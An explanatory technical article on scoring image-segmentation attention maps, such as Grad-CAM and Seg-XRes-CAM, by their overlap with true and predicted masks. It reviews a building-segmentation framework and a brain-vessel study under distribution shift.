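# Comparing attention maps with true masks and predicted masks to test explanations under distribution shift

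## Attention maps, masks and the two overlap scores

An attention map gives each pixel of an image a score that estimates how much the pixel influenced a neural network's output. The scores depend on the method used, and are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. The term covers saliency maps, class-activation maps and the attention weights inside a transformer. Doctors and engineers use these maps to check that a model relies on the right part of an image, such as a lesion rather than a scanner artefact.

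Looking at heatmaps is a weak check, since a map can look convincing and be wrong. A more exact test keeps only the map's pixels above a cut-off and measures how much the resulting region overlaps with a mask. For a model that outlines objects, that mask can be the true one or the predicted one. The true mask contains the pixels that human annotators marked as the object or anatomy, and the predicted mask contains the pixels that the model labels as the object. This gives two scores, a map–truth overlap and a map–prediction overlap. Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025), in *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models*, computed both (as XAI-GT and XAI-PM) for a network that traces blood vessels in brain scans. On scans from a dataset the network was not trained on, the map–prediction overlap was almost three times as high as the map–truth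 overlap. They took the gap as evidence that the network had learned the wrong cues.

### Two kinds of model, and what changes between datasets

A classification network assigns a whole image to a category, such as "cat" or "tumour present". Its output contains no location, so an attention map may be the only hint of where the evidence was. A segmentation network assigns a category to each pixel, so its output already marks a region. Its attention map is meant to show what led the network to label those pixels as it did, which may include more than the labelled object. For example, a network might properly use the outline of nearby bone to decide that a thin bright line is an artery, and a correct map would then highlight some of the bone.

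Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a network learns from, the source, and the data it is later used on, the target. In medical imaging, Abuzeid and colleagues trace it to differences in scanner manufacturer, imaging protocol, noise and patient demographics. Accuracy often drops after such a shift, and one suspected cause is a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

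Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 results per class from an image search engine. In those results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on held-out images from the same search engine but less well at test time, with 82% accuracy. Its attention maps had high scores on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and got 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

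The diagnosis is believable, but the maps are only part of the evidence for it, and the researchers used them mostly to find where to look. A bright patch over a face does not by itself show that the network uses gender. The skewed training data, the errors (female doctors labelled as nurses, male nurses as doctors) and the gain from retraining all support that conclusion.

### How Grad-CAM builds a map

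Those maps come from gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), a method for convolutional networks that several segmentation tools build on. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble object parts and the grid still preserves position.

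The calculation starts from y<sup>c</sup>, the score that the network gives to class c before it converts scores into probabilities. One computes the gradient of this score with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of feature map A<sup>k</sup>, numbered p = 1 to Z, gives a single weight for that feature map:

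$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

One then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative value to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Negative values are set to zero because the cells that have them probably belong to other categories in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

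A toy example with two feature maps of four cells each shows the steps. The first map has 4 and 2 in its top row, 0 and 2 in its bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 1 in its top row, 4 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of −0.5. Their weighted sum is 2 and 0.5 on top, −2 and 1 below. ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Dividing by the highest value, 2, gives 1 and 0.25 on top, 0 and 0.5 below.

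Real maps are only somewhat finer. The widely used VGG-16 network has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel patch of a 224 by 224 image. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and dividing by the maximum puts all scores between 0 and 1. The interpolation smooths the map but adds no detail, so it partly determines where the edge of a highlighted region falls. The division gives every map that is not empty a peak of 1, so a class with hardly any evidence peaks as high as an unmistakable one. The earlier averaging step also discards where in the grid the gradient was large. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying gradients and feature maps cell by cell.

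A segmentation network has a score for each pixel rather than a single y<sup>c</sup>, so someone must choose which pixels' scores to explain. Abuzeid and colleagues chose the pixels in the network's predicted mask because they wanted to explain what the network had predicted. That reason is sensible, but the choice ties the map to the predicted mask before anyone measures the overlap between them.

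### From a map to a number

The binarisation threshold τ is the cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. In the four-cell example, τ = 0.2 highlights three cells and τ = 0.3 highlights two. Selvaraju and colleagues cut their maps at 15% of the maximum, which is τ = 0.15 on a scaled map. Other researchers use a multiple of the map's mean or try a range of values.

Write A for the set of highlighted pixels, M for a mask, and |·| for the number of pixels in a set. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the two regions share, divided by the number in either:

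$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask, |A∩M| / |A|. Recall is the share of the mask that the highlighted pixels cover, |A∩M| / |M|. A map that lights up the entire image has perfect recall and poor precision, while one well-placed pixel has perfect precision and almost no recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

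$$F1 = \frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Precision}\cdot\mathrm{Recall}}{\mathrm{Precision}+\mathrm{Recall}} = \frac{2\,|A\cap M|}{|A|+|M|}$$

For two binary regions F1 is the same quantity as the Dice score, the usual measure of segmentation quality in medicine.

IoU and F1 carry the same information about a single pair of regions. The sizes |A| and |M| add up to the union plus the intersection, because the sum counts the shared pixels twice. Putting that into the denominator of F1 and dividing top and bottom by the union gives

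$$F1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so for one image and one mask, the two scores always rank a set of maps in the same order. Reporting both therefore does not provide two pieces of evidence. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, says there is no value in combining them and attributes the choice to convention, with Dice preferred in medical imaging and IoU in computer vision.

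Pang and Zhao (2026) point out in *From Formulas to Protocols* that IoU and F1 can rank methods differently once they are averaged over images. Suppose one method scores an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images and another scores 0.10 and 0.92. The second method has the higher mean IoU (0.51 to 0.50) but the lower mean F1 (0.57 to 0.67). Adding up the pixel counts over all images before computing the scores removes the conflict, but large objects then dominate the result.

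Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game, which needs no threshold, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It takes the highest pixel of the map and counts a hit if that pixel falls on the annotated object, otherwise a miss. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over object categories. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object because some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across. The map does not have to cover the object, so a method that highlights only a dog's nose can score perfectly.

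They also scored a rule that always points at the centre of the image, as a baseline for what a map can score without explaining the model. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, this rule scored 69.5%, while layer-wise relevance propagation, an actual explanation method, scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On the more crowded COCO photographs, the centre rule scored 27.7%. Pointing-game and overlap scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would score on the same images.

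The pointing game and IoU are also not interchangeable. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-18 classifier on eight datasets. On security X-rays, the mean IoU was only 0.12, but the peak fell inside the annotated box in 70% of cases. On everyday objects, the mean IoU was higher, at 0.50, but the peak fell on the object in only 22% of cases.

### A hundred pixels

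In a hypothetical image of 100 pixels, the true mask covers 10 pixels, the predicted mask 12, and the binarised attention map 15. The map shares 5 pixels with the true mask and 10 with the predicted mask, and the two masks share 6.

| Regions compared | Shared | In either | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and true mask | 5 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Map and predicted mask | 10 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
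| Predicted mask and true mask | 6 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

The map agrees much better with the predicted mask than with the true mask, and the predicted mask is itself mediocre. The map–truth IoU of 0.25 is still higher than the 0.10 that highlighting all 100 pixels would give. Pixel accuracy would make the map look excellent, because it agrees with the true mask on 85 of the 100 pixels, but 80 of those are background. People prefer IoU and F1 for small structures because these scores leave out the shared background.

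### What a high overlap is evidence of

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their central distinction between faithfulness and plausibility also applies to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and it can be high even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. They hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human labels, because those labels record what the model should have done, and wrong predictions need to be explainable as well as right ones. If a network labels a vein as an artery because of how the vein looks, a faithful map highlights the vein and scores badly against the true mask.

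They also imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. This should worry anyone who works with overlap scores, because an attention map that drifts off the anatomy whenever the segmentation fails could also be a useful alarm without explaining the failure.

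Some researchers do allow human labels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, is comparison with a ground-truth dataset, which the paper counts towards both plausibility and faithfulness (which it calls fidelity). The disagreement seems to me to disappear once we specify what the ground truth describes.

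If experimenters built the images so that they know which pixels decide the output, an attention map's overlap with those pixels measures its faithfulness. A radiologist's outline of a vessel shows where the vessel is, but not which pixels the network used.

Map–prediction overlap needs no human labels, but it does not measure faithfulness, because a copy of the predicted mask would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. Tests of faithfulness usually alter the input instead. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared those changes with the map. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254 over 2,510 images, which was higher than for the earlier methods they tried but still weak. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues started from a blank image, restored the pixels in the order of their map scores, and tracked the classifier's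 confidence. With the VGG-19 network, the correlation between this measure and IoU with human masks was 0.83 for the Input×Gradient method and 0.24 for Grad-CAM. Overlap with a human mask is therefore a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness, at least for Grad-CAM.

A trustworthy explanation is also different from a trustworthy model. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person who sees a strange map cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model failed. A faithful map of a network that relies on scanner noise will miss the vessel, but an unfaithful map of a sound network may miss it too. An unfaithful map can also land on the vessel while the network relies on something else, which is more dangerous because it reassures the user.

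Measuring both overlaps seems to resolve this ambiguity, which is much of the test's appeal. Abuzeid and colleagues interpret two high scores as a sign that the model relies on the correct features and predicts accurately, and two low scores as a sign that the map is diffuse or noisy. They take a low map–truth overlap with a moderate map–prediction overlap as a sign of a spurious correlation, because the map still fits the predicted mask but both lie outside the anatomy.

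If the predicted mask equals the true mask, the attention map overlaps both equally, so the two overlap scores can differ only where the segmentation is wrong. Because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, the gap between the scores on any one image cannot exceed 1 minus the segmentation IoU. In the 100-pixel example, that limit is 0.625 and the gap is 0.34. A distribution shift that damages the segmentation therefore allows a larger gap regardless of the explanation method. When the scores differ on new data, the network may be relying on the wrong features, the explanation method may produce a map that follows the prediction by construction, or the two masks may simply no longer agree. It is difficult to find out how much each contributes.

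## Building segmentation: the true mask and the predicted mask as references

The brain-vessel study took the idea of using both masks from work on buildings in overhead images. Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, proposed it as one of several ways to compare attention maps for segmentation networks. They used the WHU building dataset and a building segmentation network. The network's predicted masks had an IoU of 0.89 with the true masks, so the experiment shows how the two references behave when the segmentation is good.

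They compared six methods from the Grad-CAM family, which differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM use gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and records how far the class score falls. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map and records the resulting score. Eigen-CAM needs no gradients and takes the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them.

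Hammoud and colleagues thresholded each map at τ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 but published results only for 0.4, which they considered a good trade-off. The published results therefore don't show whether the methods would rank the same at another threshold.

### Removing, keeping and joining pixels

The "background only" strategy blanks out the highlighted pixels and runs the network again on what remains. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the segmentation should get much worse. The "highlighted only" strategy blanks out everything else instead, which should do little damage to the segmentation if the map is good.

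Hammoud and colleagues argue that these tests are not enough for segmentation, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and relevant pixels may not belong to the target class. They therefore added a strategy that combines the highlighted pixels with either the true mask (XAI-GT) or the predicted mask (XAI-PM). The edited image contains all the pixels in the mask and any highlighted pixels outside it.

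These are the IoU values at τ = 0.4, to be compared with 0.89 for the unedited image:

| Method | Highlighted pixels removed (lower is better) | Only highlighted pixels kept | Joined with true mask | Joined with predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Score-CAM | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
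| Eigen-CAM | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Score-CAM comes first in every column, and Hammoud and colleagues call it the most effective method. Part of its lead may come from the size of the regions it highlights. Blanking out more of an image usually damages the prediction more, and restoring more of it usually recovers more of the prediction, even if the pixels are poorly chosen. Hammoud and colleagues do not report how many pixels each method highlighted or compare the methods with random regions of the same size. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) put highlighted pixels back into a blank image for three segmentation networks and found that this kind of test tends to favour broader maps. Score-CAM also gets its weights by masking the image and checking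 the network's response, which gives it an advantage in tests that use a similar procedure.

### An edited input rather than an overlap

The numbers in the last two columns almost certainly come from running the network again on the joined image, not from measuring the overlap of the map with each mask. Hammoud and colleagues can suggest otherwise when they describe IoU as a measure of how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the true mask.

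They write that they applied every strategy to generate modified images and then counted pixels, but they don't state outright that the joined image goes back into the network. *Extending CAM-based XAI methods for Remote Sensing Imagery Segmentation* (Gizzini, Shukor and Ghandour, 2023), an earlier paper that two of them co-wrote, defines the joined image as the union of the highlighted pixels and the target pixels, and explicitly calls it the image "to be passed to the model".

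The pixel counts support this reading. For Grad-CAM, the building pixels found and missed add up to about 52,821 whichever mask is joined. The true mask has that many pixels and the predicted mask has 52,317, so both columns compare some set of pixels with the true mask. That set has 139,095 pixels in one column and 135,821 in the other, so it cannot be the attention map, which is the same in both. It also cannot be the union of the map and the true mask, which would include every building pixel and have a recall of 1, because the recall was 0.58. A fresh prediction from the network fits all of these numbers.

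Both columns therefore measure how well the network segments buildings from an edited input, not how much the map overlaps with the true or predicted mask. The first version of the preprint, *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), had a union sign in the labels ("XAI U GT" and "XAI U PM"), which the published version dropped. Abuzeid and colleagues cite the framework as the origin of their two scores, but define them as the intersection over union of map and mask.

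Two extreme maps show that the joined test and the overlap score can disagree. If a map highlights the whole image, the joined image is the original image, and the network gets its usual 0.89. The same map's overlap with the true mask is only 0.20, because buildings cover about a fifth of the pixels. A copy of the predicted mask overlaps perfectly with the prediction but adds nothing when joined with it, so it does no better than an empty map. A map can improve its result on the joined test only by highlighting pixels outside the predicted mask, which lowers its overlap with that mask.

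The figure of 0.20 is also a useful baseline for the table, because labelling every pixel as building would give that score. With Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, the network scored 0.19 on the joined images, no better than this baseline, even though every building pixel was visible.

The result also depends on how one measures the network's output. Gizzini and colleagues also used joined images, but measured entropy, which is low when the network is confident about a pixel's class and high when its probabilities are evenly spread. Eigen-CAM came last of the six on that measure, with entropy rising by 71%, compared with 34% for Score-CAM. In the later experiment, which used IoU, Eigen-CAM came second. The set-up may also have changed in other ways between the papers, but there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree, since a network can be confident about a pixel's class and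 still be wrong.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

The published tables have the same numbers as the preprint's. In both versions, the text contradicts the tables, most importantly for the predicted mask. The text gives an IoU with that mask of 0.45 for Score-CAM and 0.41 for Eigen-CAM, while the tables give 0.35 and 0.29.

The tables are more believable than the text because their IoU values follow from the pixel counts printed beside them. The text also describes the results for the two masks as closely mirroring each other, which fits IoU values of 0.34 and 0.35 but hardly 0.34 and 0.45. The text's precision, recall and IoU for Score-CAM are roughly consistent with one another, so they may be left over from a different run.

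The paper has similar errors elsewhere. In the "highlighted only" test, Score-CAM's precision is 0.94 in the text but 0.29 in the table. The tables can also be wrong. For the same test, they list a 58.96-point rise in missed building pixels for Eigen-CAM, but the counts imply 46.12. Score-CAM still ranks first, but anyone who quotes the paper should take the numbers from the tables and check them against the counts.

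### Why the two masks give nearly the same result

On the unedited images, the network wrongly labelled 2,886 background pixels as building and missed 3,390 building pixels. The predicted mask and the true mask therefore differ in 6,276 pixels, or 2.4% of a 512 by 512 image. Joining a map with either mask gives almost the same picture, so the network would probably respond similarly to both.

Hammoud and colleagues take the match between the two columns as evidence that the explanation methods are reliable. This does not follow, because a map of random noise would probably produce the same match. Real overlap scores would have the same problem, since they could differ by at most about 0.11 here, whatever the map looked like. Agreement between the references is evidence that the segmentation is accurate, but comparing the two masks tests that more directly.

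A high overlap with both masks would not validate a map either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes explanation methods whose maps remain coherent and plausible even when the network's weights are random, and notes that some of them resemble contour detection. Roofs tend to have sharp edges, so a method that only traces edges would put many of its highlights close to the buildings in both masks, even if the network had learned nothing about buildings.

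### When a good map should leave the mask

Hammoud and colleagues' main conclusion about the network is that it needs a building's surroundings as well as the building itself. If they are right, a perfect overlap between the attention map and the building mask would suggest that the map omits surroundings the network uses.

Part of their argument is weak. They treat the many false positives as a sign that surrounding pixels help the network, but if these are background pixels that the network mislabelled after the edit, they are a sign that the edit harmed its predictions. The same tables show more clearly that pixels outside the buildings affect how the network labels the buildings. Every image joined with the true mask contains all the building pixels, so the six methods differ only in which surroundings they restore. The network found 86% of the building pixels with Score-CAM's surroundings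 and 58% with Grad-CAM's, compared with 94% on the whole image.

It is less clear that the network uses those pixels as evidence, as a person might use a driveway or a shadow. Blanking out most of an image is itself a distribution shift, and the network may simply react badly to large blank areas because its training included none. Given only the pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted, it labelled 73% of the background as building, which looks more like a malfunction than the effect of missing context. Gizzini and colleagues were surprised by the large drops in their version of this test and attributed them to how much of the image they had masked.

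An older method deals with some of these problems. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, also keep the object visible and blank out the rest, but they then search for the smallest piece of the surroundings that restores the network's original confidence inside the object. Write R for the object's region, f<sub>c</sub>(x) for the network's per-pixel prediction for class c on image x, and S for the map of restored surroundings. If x<sub>R,S</sub> is the image with only the object and those surroundings visible, the method looks for the S that minimises

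$$\lambda\,\lVert S\rVert_1+\frac{\lVert R\circ\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x_{R,S}),\,0\big)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

The first term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the map's values, so a map does not score better just for being broad. The second term is the average loss of confidence inside the object. If the object alone is enough to prevent that loss, the best map is empty.

To test grid saliency, Hoyer and colleagues made images in which they knew what the useful context was. Each image showed a handwritten digit over two background textures, one in the upper half and one in the lower. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. Networks trained on these sets segmented that digit worse when the textures no longer matched, so they had learned to rely on the texture. Grid saliency placed over 90% of its context scores in the half with the planted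 texture, while three gradient-based methods placed about 50% there, no better than chance. Because the useful context lies outside the digit, a map that correctly highlights it has almost no overlap with the true mask.

They also applied the method to Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. When the network correctly labelled a rider, 22% of the context scores fell on bicycles. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, the share on bicycles fell to 10% and the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. When it mistook a pedestrian for a rider, bicycles received 18% of the context scores, compared with 3% when it labelled the pedestrian correctly.

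A bicycle is a sensible clue that the person above it is a rider, but similar clues can mislead. In one image, the network labelled the head, shoulders and arms of a pedestrian pushing a stroller as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles, which look like handlebars. In another, from the COCO photographs, a network mistook a cow on a road for a horse and got it right once the researchers removed the surroundings. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which horses were more likely than cows to appear on roads. Context that helps on familiar data can therefore cause errors after a distribution shift. An overlap score is low whether the context helps or misleads, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two.

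Sakib and colleagues are stricter about pixels outside the mask. They blank out the top 20% of pixels by map score, first inside the true mask and then outside it, and record how much the network's average confidence inside the mask changes each time. They call the ratio of the outside effect to the inside effect "leakage" and treat a high value as undesirable. This makes sense if the network is meant to recognise objects without help from their surroundings, but it is harder to defend as a criticism of the map. If blanking out a highlighted bicycle lowers the network's confidence in the rider, the map is correct to highlight the bicycle, and any fault is in the network.

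## Brain-vessel segmentation: both scores before and after a change of dataset

The building network's predicted masks nearly matched the true masks. Abuzeid and colleagues computed the two overlaps for a network with much less accurate predictions. They trained it to trace arteries in CT angiograms, which are CT scans made after an injection of contrast dye, and then ran it on angiograms from another dataset. Its Dice score fell from 0.860 to 0.290.

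### The network and the two datasets

The network is a U-Mamba, a variant of the U-Net design that is standard in medical segmentation. An encoder turns the image into progressively smaller grids of features, a decoder enlarges them again, and shortcuts between the two carry fine detail across. U-Mamba adds state-space layers, which read the positions in a feature map as one long sequence and pass a running summary from each position to the next. This lets distant parts of a scan affect each other with computation that grows in proportion to the number of positions, whereas a transformer's grows with the square of that number. U-Mamba has no transformer-style attention weights, so the attention maps in this study come from gradients.

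The source scans come from the aneurysm-detection challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset* (Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) describes 7,202 image series from 21 institutions, but only 178 of them, from 105 patients, have 3D vessel masks. Some of these are MR scans, so fewer than 178 CT angiograms have masks. All 105 patients have an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery, and the masks include visible aneurysms as part of the vessel.

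The target scans show the Circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. *The TopCoW Challenge* (Yang, Musio and colleagues, 2023) collected them from 200 patients at a stroke centre in Zurich and released 125 for training. A Siemens scanner produced all but one of the 200 CT scans. Patients with large aneurysms in the region were not eligible.

Abuzeid and colleagues measured how the two sets of scans differ:

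| Measure | Source (RSNA) | Target (TopCoW) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing within a slice (mm) | 0.457 | 0.452 |
| Slice thickness (mm) | 1.114 | 0.715 |
| Mean brightness, 0–80 HU window | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Background noise, standard deviation (HU) | 2.37 | 7.96 |
| Mean vessel diameter (mm) | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Standard deviation of diameter (mm) | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| 99th percentile of diameter (mm) | 9.39 | 4.46 |
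| Largest diameter (mm) | 26.74 | 5.93 |

Abuzeid and colleagues infer from the similar brightness that tissue contrast is not the main difference between the datasets. But their comparison uses a window of 0 to 80 Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0. That window covers brain tissue, whereas arteries full of contrast dye usually measure several hundred HU. The comparison therefore leaves out the vessels, which could well be brighter in one dataset than in the other.

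Thinner slices are noisier because fewer X-ray photons contribute to each one. But if noise grows with the inverse square root of thickness, the thinner slices would raise it by a factor of only about 1.25, and the measured factor is 3.4. Most of the extra noise must come from something else, such as the scanner settings, the image reconstruction or the choice of background region, which the paper does not describe. The difference in diameters is easier to explain, since one dataset selected patients with aneurysms and the other excluded large aneurysms.

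The two datasets also use different rules for labelling the true masks. Abuzeid and colleagues mention that the target labels are limited to the Circle of Willis, but they don't list labelling among the main factors behind the shift. The RSNA masks include the internal carotid artery where it runs through the bone of the skull base, all segments of the middle and anterior cerebral arteries, and the vertebral and cerebellar arteries. In the TopCoW CT scans, Yang and colleagues labelled the carotid only after it leaves the bone, and they usually followed the large arteries no further than the first major fork. A network that had learned the RSNA rules perfectly would therefore label vessels that count as background in TopCoW.

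The labels should agree fairly well on the vessels that both datasets cover. The RSNA team drafted its masks with a model pretrained on TopCoW segmentations and retrained the model as it added cases. Neuroradiologists reviewed the results.

### The fall in accuracy

A change of hospital can do less damage than this. Yang and colleagues tested the six best challenge entries on CT angiograms from hospitals in Germany and China, and all six had a median Dice above 0.80. Their task was easier than the U-Mamba's, because the same team had labelled the training and test scans by the same rules and the scores covered only a box around the Circle of Willis.

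Abuzeid and colleagues also scored the U-Mamba slice by slice. On source data, 24.4% of slices had a Dice above 0.65 and 1.8% had 0.4 or less. Most of the rest (70.5% of all slices) contained no vessels, and the network correctly marked no vessels in them. On target data, 0.9% of slices had a Dice above 0.65 and 43.8% had 0.4 or less, so the failure extended beyond a few difficult slices. The paper does not state whether the source test scans were new to the network. If they were not, the source scores are too high and exaggerate the drop on target data.

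### From Grad-CAM to Seg-XRes-CAM

Grad-CAM needs a single score to differentiate, and a segmentation network has one for every pixel. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, solved this in the simplest way. Their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, takes a set Ω of output pixels and adds up their scores for class c:

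$$s=\sum_{q\in\Omega} y^c_q$$

The sum s then replaces the class score, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in Grad-CAM. Ω can be a single pixel, an object or the whole image. In a street scene, with Ω set to all pixels and c to "sky", the map highlighted a tree most strongly. The tree may be a real clue to where the sky is, since the sky tends to begin where the tree ends.

Each feature map gets only one weight, so the position of Ω does not directly affect where the highlights fall. Vinogradova and colleagues point out that when Ω is a single pixel, the highlights can lie outside the part of the image that could have affected that pixel's score.

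Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, regard this as a flaw. If the region of interest is in the bottom right corner, they argue, the top left corner is unlikely to have affected it, yet Seg-Grad-CAM treats both corners alike. Their method keeps the gradients in place and multiplies them with the feature maps cell by cell, as HiResCAM does for classifiers. It adds a pooling step that controls how coarse the gradients are:

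$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big)$$

Pool divides the grid of gradients into windows and replaces each window with its mean or maximum. Up enlarges the result to the original grid size, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. A one-cell window leaves the gradients unchanged, which gives HiResCAM. Mean pooling over the whole grid gives Grad-CAM.

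The four-cell example that illustrated Grad-CAM shows the difference this makes. The first feature map had 4 and 2 in the top row, 0 and 2 in the bottom row, and a weight of 0.5, which could be the average of the gradients 1.5 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The second had 0 and 1 in the top row, 4 and 0 in the bottom row, and a weight of −0.5, which could be the average of the gradients 0 and 0 in the top row and −2 and 0 in the bottom row.

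Seg-Grad-CAM uses only the two averages and gives the same scaled map as before, with 1 and 0.25 on top and 0 and 0.5 below. The unpooled version multiplies cell by cell, giving 6 and 1 on top and −8 and 0 below, which becomes 1 and 0.17 on top and two zeros below. The bottom right cell is now zero because its gradients were zero. Max pooling over all four cells replaces every gradient in the first map with 1.5 and every gradient in the second with 0, which removes the negative evidence. The scaled map is then 1 and 0.5 on top and 0 and 0.5 below. At τ = 0.3, Seg-Grad-CAM highlights two cells, the unpooled version one, and the max-pooled version three.

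Hasany and colleagues checked their method mainly by eye, on a few photographs and abdominal CT slices. Its maps were more similar than Seg-Grad-CAM's to those of RISE, a slower method that covers random parts of the image and records how the segmentation of the chosen region changes. None of the three networks they used was a state-space model, in which a feature at one position may carry information from far away.

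They also blanked out everything except the highlighted pixels and ran the network again. The maps tended to be too fine, leaving too little of the image for the network to repeat its prediction. Max pooling gave coarser and more reliable maps than mean pooling.

### The settings in the brain-vessel study

Abuzeid and colleagues chose a max-pooling window of one cell, which means no pooling. They averaged the maps from seven layers, two in the encoder and five in the decoder, citing later work by Hasany's group that found a single layer can give an incomplete explanation. They set Ω to the network's predicted mask.

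The last two choices both make the map look more like the predicted mask. Vinogradova and colleagues saw that between the middle of a U-Net and its output, maps from later layers look more like the predicted mask. They found the middle layers, where the grid is smallest, more informative than those near the end of the decoder.

In most networks of this type, the vessel score at a pixel is a weighted sum of the final decoder layer's features at that pixel, plus a constant. If the U-Mamba follows this pattern, the gradient of s is the same set of weights at every pixel in the predicted mask and zero elsewhere. Multiplying the gradient by the features and summing the products then gives a map that equals the vessel score minus the constant inside the predicted mask and zero outside it. This is only one of the seven maps in the average, and the earlier layers' maps can have highlights spread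 over a wider area. The averaging formula also doesn't specify whether each map is first scaled to the same range, so some layers may count for much more than others.

Using the predicted mask is reasonable when the prediction is good. Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, developed the unpooled method at about the same time under another name, and also explained predicted pixels. Their networks had F1 scores between 0.865 and 0.996, and in their examples the maps closely surrounded a wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour. They warn that wrongly labelled or missed pixels make such maps less explainable, which is a concern for the U-Mamba on TopCoW, where its Dice was 0.290.

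### Choosing the method by its overlap

To decide on a method, Abuzeid and colleagues compared three candidates by how well their maps overlapped with the true vessels at τ = 0.3:

| Method | Source IoU | Source precision | Source recall | Target IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.0102 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.0055 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, 2×2 window | 0.1863 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.0641 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, 1×1 window | 0.4671 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.1018 |

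Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the highlighted region relative to the mask. On source data, this region was about 70 times as large as the vessels for Seg-Grad-CAM, about 4 times for the 2×2 window and 0.9 times for the 1×1 window. The ranking mostly measures how fine the maps are, because arteries are only a few pixels wide and a coarse map almost always has a low IoU, even if it reflects what the network used.

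It is also a ranking by plausibility, because the map that looks most like the anatomy scores highest. Hasany and colleagues instead asked whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the network to repeat its prediction, and they thought their finer maps fell short by that measure. Abuzeid and colleagues did not run such a test on the U-Mamba.

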